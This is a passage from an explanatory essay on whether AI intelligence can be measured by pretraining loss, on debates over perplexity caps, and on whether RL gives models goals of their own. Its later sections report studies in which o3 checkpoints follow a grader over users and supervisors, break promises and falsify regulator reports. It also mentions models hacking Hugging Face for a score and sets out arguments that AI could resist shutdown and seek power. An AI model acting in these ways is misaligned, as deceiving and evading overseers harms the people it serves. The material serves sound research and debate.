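The scaling argument holds only if larger training runs produce better predictors and better predictors are more capable. Researchers had good evidence for the first condition by 2022, but senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing about the second in December 2026.

### Scaling laws and benchmark scores

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes. They found that, as long as the model and its data grew along with the computing, loss was proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore lowered the loss by about 11%. Researchers call such rules scaling laws. A developer can use one to estimate a large model's loss from the results of a few small models, before paying to train the large one.

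In 2022 the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and A and B are constants. As the model and its data grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero. What remains is E, the loss that no model can avoid because the text itself is partly unpredictable.

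Neither formula has a term for solving equations or writing software. In 2024, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* examined how prediction relates to such abilities in about 30 public base models, meaning models that have only been through pretraining. It compared the number of bits each model needed per character of text with its average score on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The results lay close to a straight line.

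This is good evidence about base models, but it doesn't show what happens when developers add RL. The straight line may also arise because the benchmarks are statistically close to the training data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) argues that this is probably the case when a model has both low training loss and high benchmark scores. A model that predicts exam papers well will also answer questions that resemble them, but it might do much worse on a job that few people have written about, such as untangling one hospital's home-made booking system.

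### How a capability index works

Single benchmarks become less useful as models improve, so researchers need a longer-lasting measure of ability to compare with loss over several years. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%, but GPT-4 reached 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and two excellent models will get similar scores even if one is far better.

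Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get around this by joining many benchmarks together. They assume that each model has a single capability c, and that each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ignoring points from guessing, a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

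A model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, and one whose capability is far above it scores close to 100%. The researchers then look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose model A scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1, and model B scores 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 4, with a slope of 1 for both. The formula gives A a capability of 2 and B a capability of 3, so B is ahead despite its lower score. The two can be compared, though neither took the other's benchmark, because other models took both and their scores show how much harder the second one is.

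Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of about 200 models from about 40 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuing version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has adapted the index for its own use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones. Both versions have an arbitrary zero point and units, so differences between scores are meaningful, but a score of 150 doesn't indicate twice the capability of a score of 75.

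A capability index is closer to the goal-achievement definition than to the prediction definition, because most benchmarks reward finishing a task. It doesn't address the pluralists' objection, because it assumes the single scale they reject. Ho and colleagues concede that one number oversimplifies, and that developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without improving it generally. Useful tests are also in short supply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

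### OpenAI publishes its losses

Companies rarely disclose how well their models predict text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did so on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) says that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

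OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

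*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. He writes that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". He expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, and today's auditing methods to work less well. He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

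OpenAI computes these losses with natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. For a model with that loss, the next token of code would be about as hard to predict, on average, as a coin toss. The loss doesn't show what the model could do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

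*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in his measure. Losses are hard to compare between labs, and a given loss isn't tied to evaluations that someone could act on. Perplexity also misses advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to judge how much a given fall in loss matters. Going from 0.70 to 0.65 on OpenAI's code removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only an eighth if the floor is 0.30. Important abilities could also depend on the last small part of the avoidable loss, where even a large gain in understanding would barely reduce the total.

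### Limits relative to people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes OpenAI's two principles: the limits should evolve, and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

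Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they don't say where it should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes thinks the post is an elaborate way of saying there are no limits.

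Unlike an IQ score, which ranks a person against other people, perplexity has no obvious human level. The largest Qwen3 model in Greene's test came close to the lower of the estimates Shannon based on people's guesses. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a fairly small model from 2025 may already predict text about as well as people do. Few would conclude that it was as intelligent as a person. A limit on AI "relative to people" therefore needs some other measure of the human level.

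### Can anyone compare the losses?

A model splits a text into tokens before predicting it, and the split affects its perplexity score. Suppose two models each need four bits to encode a word. The model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 16, while the model that splits it into two tokens of two bits each has a perplexity of 4 per token, even though both predict the word equally well.

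Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing surprisal per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. One way is to divide the total surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens.

The difficulty can also arise within one company. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. OpenAI again changed how it splits text into tokens for GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this.

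Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI measured loss on code, which developers have emphasised more in training recent models. If that explains the sudden improvement in 2026, the models may have improved much less at predicting everything else. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code was small.

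The blog points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. By the prediction definition, OpenAI's main models hardly became more intelligent during this slow part of the curve. Anyone who used both models will find this hard to accept. The blog concludes that, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the same graph more favourably. He finds it fascinating how well a measure of next-token prediction still correlates with how good the models seem in practice. His view fits 2026, when both loss and abilities improved quickly, better than the three years before.

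### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, worked on the 2020 scaling laws. On 4 December he published Anthropic's own loss curve and a response to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

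The first is that it leaves out RL. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, and the Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures, with approximate losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of this gain came from RL, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

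GPT-4o also scored far lower than o3 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (5% against 75.7%), although o3 had been trained on the public puzzles and used far more computing power. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a 0.002 drop in loss.

Suppose developers had agreed never to train a model with a loss below 0.890. That limit, based on loss alone, would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model, which scored 12 points higher.

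This example counts against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI's proposal is slightly different, since Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge and later training as the stage that lets the model use it. If that is right, GPT-4.5 had more knowledge to draw on and might have overtaken o3 after similar RL, which is a reason to worry about it. A cap on loss could then help limit what developers can build from a model, even if loss is a weak indicator of what the model can already do.

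Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 also suggests that loss matters when the later training is similar. OpenAI had trained neither model to work through long chains of reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. That is only one pair of models, and they may have differed in other ways.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs can manipulate the measure. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his argument that a lab could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The lab could then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

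His third objection is about safety. If a cap on loss stops developers from improving pretraining beyond some point, they will put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and he says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. So a cap might make the next model less trustworthy as well as less capable than it would have been.

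Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already included the last of these, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how a lab divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but are harder to define. Two labs can compute loss on the same file, but could reasonably disagree about what counts as evading a monitor.

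### Ivanov's estimate

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve a lot without better prediction, but a few chosen models can't show how much of the total improvement happens that way. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, published on 30 November, estimates that share using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which work through a problem before answering. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

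Ivanov fitted the formula

index = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The index in this formula is Epoch's public one, and the loss is that of the base model before later training, adjusted for differences in tokens. The coefficient c is how much the index rises each year among models with equally good pretraining. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores, and the estimate of c is 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so c is 52% of that overall rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

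If the same pattern held under a cap, the best models would gain about 14 points in two years instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, and thinks this might still be worthwhile.

The study is also relevant to Ord's worry about code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and the result hardly changed. This suggests that code is a reasonable sample of text for ranking open-weight models. But the study can't rule out an artefact in OpenAI's curve, because nobody outside OpenAI can run its base models on other text.

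Ivanov doesn't know whether the 52% applies to the leading closed models. Even if it does, it is hard to use to predict the effect of a cap, because the 19 models come from a period when labs could improve pretraining freely. Under a cap, labs would move money and researchers into RL, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up. It might also slow down, if there is soon little left for RL to improve in a model whose pretraining no longer gets better.

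The release date reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, including RL, longer reasoning before each answer, and developers' closer attention to the benchmarks in the index. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come from better preparation for the tests.

### Would a cap help anyway?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports a cap despite most of these problems. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version, in which developers agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would help, though less than other ways of slowing development.

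Larsen and colleagues agree with Kaplan that labs could cheat. A capable model could do almost everything without the letter Z, but if it assigned Z zero probability, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to catch, because a company might have a legitimate reason to stop training purely on next-token prediction or to change how it splits text into tokens. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give models extra training to bring out any ability a company has hidden.

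Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens while the cap is in force. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them on the largest models. A company that broke the cap, or waited for it to end, could then apply all these methods at once and return to something close to the old trend. Anyone who stole the methods could do the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research into training methods as well.

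They also think pretraining may already be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even more intelligent systems despite the cap. In that case, a lasting slowdown would have to cover more than perplexity. They still favour starting with perplexity, because the first version would create a standard that labs could amend, and a delay is useful even if some faster progress follows. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers caps on computing power or delays before deployment, and calls perplexity a bad way to limit capabilities.

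### Loss as a guide to danger

Falling loss is a good reason to expect new abilities. Loss and benchmark scores improved together across base models in 2024, and loss has a large role in Ivanov's formula even for models with extensive later training. When the loss of a lab's models starts falling seven times as fast, safety testers should assume that their old tests may no longer cover what the lab's next model can do.

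Steady loss is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. Anyone who had watched only OpenAI's pretraining curve from 2023 to late 2025 would have seen little happening, apart from GPT-4.5, while RL turned chatbots into systems that could reason through long problems. For threat models that involve planning, this is the wrong kind of error, because the improvement that the curve missed was in finishing tasks. (Whether RL also gives a system goals of its own is a further question.)

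Someone who defines intelligence as prediction can accept all this by saying that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than o3, but o3 made better use of its intelligence. Pachocki similarly describes other techniques as ways of harnessing a compressor. But under this definition, two equally intelligent models can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so limiting intelligence would not be enough to limit danger.

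RL trains a model to give answers that score highly, which are often not the most likely continuations of a text. A model can therefore become more useful while its loss on ordinary text gets worse, so measuring loss again after RL wouldn't fix the definition.

Evidence could settle the disagreement about how far pretraining limits what later training can achieve. A lab could take several base models with different losses, give each the same RL, and compare the results on tasks that none of them had been trained on. If the final scores closely followed the losses, a cap on loss would also limit what RL could produce. If weaker base models caught up after enough RL, the cap would mostly change how labs spend their money.

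## Does greater intelligence bring goals of its own?

According to the agency argument, systems that become intelligent enough will also develop goals of their own. How much evidence is needed to support it depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Under the goal-achievement definition, a highly intelligent system is already an agent, since it can only score well by choosing actions that bring about outcomes. AIXI, which gets the top score, is an agent by construction. Under the prediction definition, a highly intelligent system may or may not be an agent, and the imagined text predictor is not one.

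An AI can be an agent without having goals of its own. An agent that moves a hospital's records to new software is pursuing a goal the hospital gave it, and if the staff then ask it to draft a letter, it drafts the letter. An agent with a goal of its own, such as keeping its access to the records, would carry that goal from one job to the next. It might word the letter so that nobody thought of withdrawing its access.

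Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals doesn't require a more intelligent system to have goals of its own. In Legg and Hutter's framework, each environment rewards something different, so an agent that openly stuck to one goal would score lower wherever that goal wasn't rewarded. So even someone who thinks intelligent systems are agents by definition needs evidence that they have lasting goals.

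### Predictors that imitate agents

Before large language models, writers on AI risk mostly argued about three designs, which the blog Astral Codex Ten described in January 2023. An agent whose goal is to stop global warming pursues that goal without further instructions. A genie carries out one order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next. An oracle only answers questions. "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus, argued that language models like GPT are none of these.

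Janus compared a model that has learned to predict text to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person walking across a room and a stone rolling down a hill, but the person's goals aren't part of those laws. The model can continue a nurse's diary or a murderer's confession in the style of either. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it writes simulacra. A character may have goals even if the model has none.

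This view leads to a threat model in which a harmless predictor imitates a harmful agent. If a prompt opens a story about an AI that lies to its makers, a good prediction of the rest will contain lies. The result is only fiction in a chat window, but if the model's output controls a hospital's software, an imitation of a deceitful agent can delete as many records as a real one. Unlike Cotra's threat model, this one doesn't require a lasting plan, because a different prompt would produce a different character.

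In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined how people could get useful work out of a stronger predictor by choosing what to put in the prompt. A researcher might supply the title and date of a brilliant future paper on AI safety and let the model predict the text. But the most likely author of such a paper may be an AI. If that AI is malicious, an accurate prediction will include any manipulation the AI would have put in.

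The danger grows with the quality of the work requested. Suppose AI systems will write 1% of the papers in a field, but each of their papers is 50 times as likely as a person's to contain a breakthrough. AI systems will then write about a third of the breakthrough papers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested asking only for work that people could plausibly have done, and describing circumstances in which a powerful AI is unlikely to exist.

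Both works fit purely pretrained models better than current ones. RL changes which continuations a model produces, so after heavy RL a model is no longer a neutral rule that runs any character equally well. The main empirical question is what RL replaces that rule with.

### A scientist that doesn't act

Some researchers want developers to keep prediction and agency apart. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty.

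The proposed Scientist AI differs from a simulator in how it treats what people write. When a company's brochure claims that a drug is safe, a simulator, which is trained to predict text, learns to produce similar sentences. A Scientist AI should learn that the company made the claim and estimate separately whether the drug is safe, so it would be less likely to repeat people's lies.

Bengio and colleagues hope that such a system could speed up research, including research on AI safety. They would also use it as a guardrail for agents that other people build. If the hospital's agent tried to delete a batch of damaged records, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and other software would block the deletion if the estimate was too high. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

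In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the Scientist AI. To work as a guardrail, the Scientist AI must keep up with the agents it checks. If an agent understands computer networks much better than the Scientist AI does, the agent could propose an action that the Scientist AI fails to recognise as dangerous.

### Why developers build agents anyway

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that systems without agency will lose to agents. A tool AI analyses a problem and recommends what to do, and a person decides. One of its disadvantages is commercial. A trading program that must wait for a person to approve every trade will be slower than one that trades by itself.

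Gwern's other reason is that thinking itself involves making choices, such as which data to look at, which calculation to run next and when to stop. A diagnostic program that can choose which blood test to order will usually learn more than one that has to work with whatever results arrive. Training a system to make such choices well makes it more of an agent. So even a developer who cares only about accurate answers has a reason to build an agent.

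Events since then have mostly supported Gwern. Much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from RL, which taught it to reason at length, and a model doing this must repeatedly choose what to work out next. Bengio and colleagues also say the leading companies are increasingly focused on general-purpose agents.

But this argument is about what developers will choose to build, and it gives no reason to think that a predictor will become an agent just by predicting better. Agreements or laws could in principle keep predictors from being turned into agents, though this would make them somewhat less useful. The rules would have to cover more than the model, because anyone with a good enough predictor can build an agent without changing the model's loss, by repeatedly asking it what an expert would do next and passing each answer to a program that carries it out.

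### World models inside agents

The two definitions are also mathematically connected. Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the rules linking actions to results don't change. The agent receives its goals as instructions, and a goal can consist of many steps, such as visiting the pharmacy, then a ward, then the pharmacy again. The agent can make mistakes, but for every goal up to a certain number of steps, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

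Under these conditions, an observer can work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each result. For example, an experimenter could offer a hospital robot a choice of two goals for its next 100 presses of an unreliable lift's call button: the lift must come at most 60 times, or it must come more than 60 times. The robot chooses by turning left or right before it starts pressing. If it is competent, it will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. The experimenter then repeats the offer with 61, 62 and so on. If the robot switches from the second goal to the first at around 70, the experimenter can infer that the lift comes about 70% of the time.

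Goals with more steps allow a more precise estimate, and quadrupling the number of steps roughly halves the largest error the theorem permits. An agent that can achieve only one-step goals need not contain a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything around them and to environments with randomness, which brings it closer to real conditions.

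The theorem derives a predictive model from an agent, but a system can have a predictive model without being an agent. A weather service's program contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but has no preference about the weather. To make it an agent, someone would have to add a ranking of outcomes and a way of choosing actions.

The theorem also has no bearing on where goals come from, since the experimenter supplies all of them. An agent that met the theorem's conditions perfectly would pursue whatever goal it received, including the opposite of the previous one. The result is useful for safety because, as Richens and colleagues point out, the world model must be present in the agent's internal activity. Researchers who learned to read it could find out what the agent expects its actions to do.

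### Doing what scores well and wanting to score well

RL might give a model lasting goals, because it rewards success at thousands of tasks and the model may learn to pursue something they all have in common. Researchers have most closely studied one possibility, the grader's approval. Kaplan's warning that a cap on loss would push developers towards RL rests on a related worry.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. A reward-hacking model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend, while a reward-seeking model reasons about what would score highly and acts accordingly. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles, but it wasn't seeking reward in Meinke's sense because it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward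 without hacking, for example if it considers faking the result of a software test, concludes that a grader would probably notice, and does the work honestly.

Testers cannot determine a model's motive from the honest work in Meinke's example, because a model that does the work for its own sake would behave the same way. Their behavior would differ only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) created such conflicts artificially and measured whether the model followed the grader or the developers.

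They trained models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, because a capable model may recognise a test if the prompt describes the grader's wishes. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader favours a compact way of writing a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer a longer one. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy writes code in the style that the grader favours in its documents, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI systems behave, so the model has no example to imitate.

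The documents had to set two parties against each other because, in early trials where they described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right one. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

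The most important results come from four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one RL run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The models' preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

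A further experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

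Each copy also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version consistently did what it thought the grader would reward. It was more dishonest than the early version when it thought dishonesty would be rewarded and more honest when it thought honesty would be, so it had not acquired a stable preference for either. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

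Yudkowsky's standard for attributing preferences is that doing so should help predict what happens next, and the o3 results partly meet it. Someone who saw only the tests of coding style and guessed that the late version sought the grader's approval would have correctly predicted that it would break promises.

The study doesn't show why the model wants approval, if it does. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further training. Both would side with the grader in all of these tests. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

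Evidence from other models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. One model shifted towards the grader's preferred list style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which weakening the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

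However, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that this kind of RL doesn't necessarily produce a reward-seeker.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

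Training can make a trait more common without rewarding the trait itself. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, and in 20 of the attempts it thinks about how the grader will score it. Those 20 attempts average 0.8 points, and the other 80 average 0.5. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share in which the model thinks about the grader rises from 20% to about 29% (16/56).

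Biologists describe natural selection with a formula that covers this case, the Price equation. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

In the example, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.048 and the average reward is 0.56, so the frequency rises by about 0.086. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the idea on a simple simulated policy and on small language models. In the simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers varied how strongly an irrelevant trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that never appeared could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

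Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a broader framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They split changes in how often a trait appears into separate training pressures that researchers can measure. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, explains the reasoning with a toy model. A system can succeed at a task through a skill specific to that task or by working out what the grader wants. Suppose developers have 1,000 rounds of practice to use. If they use them all on one task, the specific skill gets up to 1,000 rounds and may become very good. If they spread them evenly over 100 tasks, each specific skill gets at most ten, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can improve in all 1,000. With enough variety,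 the general habit comes to dominate even if it was rare at the start.

The post calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic, such as that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is thinking about the grader. The conclusion also requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so in real models.

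A general strategy also need not be a bad one. A commenter on the post notes that arithmetic is useful in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of working out what the user intends and doing it. Where graders reward exactly what users intend, doing what the user intends earns as much reward as reward-seeking, so this argument doesn't favour either strategy. Reward-seeking has an advantage wherever a grader can be fooled, so better graders should weaken the pressure towards it.

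Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Several motivations can produce the same behaviour during training, so selection alone doesn't determine which one a model ends up with. Højmark and colleagues describe a program that was meant to collect a coin at the end of a game level but learned to run to the right instead. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such unintended behaviour in over 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as an important influence.

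### Assigned goals and lasting ones

Part of the dispute is now settled. Current agents built from text predictors can pursue goals that people assign, choose how to reach them, and work out what a goal requires without being told, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The o3 experiments go further, because nobody gave the late version the goal of pleasing its grader at the expense of OpenAI's leadership. RL can therefore give a model a goal that its developers didn't intend, and that goal can guide the model on several kinds of task. Meinke thinks this already matters outside the laboratory. He cites an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get a high score, although training had surely never rewarded that act.

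It is less clear whether such a target is a goal across contexts, like the hospital agent's hypothetical goal of keeping its access. To be one, it would have to guide the model in both conversation and programming, including when the model believed that no grader would ever see the result. Evidence that it persisted through later training would be stronger. A model whose final goal was approval might have nothing to aim at without a grader, while one that sought approval to protect another aim could then pursue that aim. Testers could try to make a model believe that nobody is checking and see whether a consistent aim appears.

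These experiments also don't show that intelligence caused the reward-seeking. The late versions of o3 had received more RL than the early ones, and RL also makes models more capable, so ability and reward-seeking could have risen together without one causing the other. A fairer test would compare equally capable models that had received very different amounts of RL. If only the models with more RL sought their grader's approval, the goals would come from how developers train AI systems, and developers could try to change the training without making the systems less intelligent.

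## Does the case for power-seeking AI use one meaning of intelligence?

An AI system could have a goal of its own and still be harmless. If all it wanted was to count the grains of sand on an island, people could apparently leave it to get on with the job. Those who expect such a system to seek power anyway usually rely on three premises:

- AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it (the singularity claim).
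- More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake (the orthogonality thesis).
- Agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as survival and resources (instrumental convergence).

### Any goal, similar means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He takes intelligence to be roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". This skill can serve almost any goal, with a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom claims only that the other combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and some might be much harder to build than others. Armstrong,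 in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis and uses AIXI as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that could have almost any goal.

Instrumental convergence goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot that aims to play good chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if nobody has given it a fear of death. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies similar reasoning to resources. Most goals require matter, energy or computing, and having more of these usually allows better results. The article calls such tendencies "drives" and predicts that systems will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

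Bostrom's own list also includes keeping one's present goals, reasoning better and developing better technology. Even an AI that wanted to make only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check and recheck that there were 32. It would have no reason to stop unless the resources had a better use. The sand counter could recount its island in the same way, and people who might turn it off would threaten the count. Bostrom warns that such an AI might cooperate with people while this served its goal and turn against them once it no longer did.

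### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, but only by giving "intelligence" a different meaning in each. If they are right, the two claims cannot be combined to show that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction).

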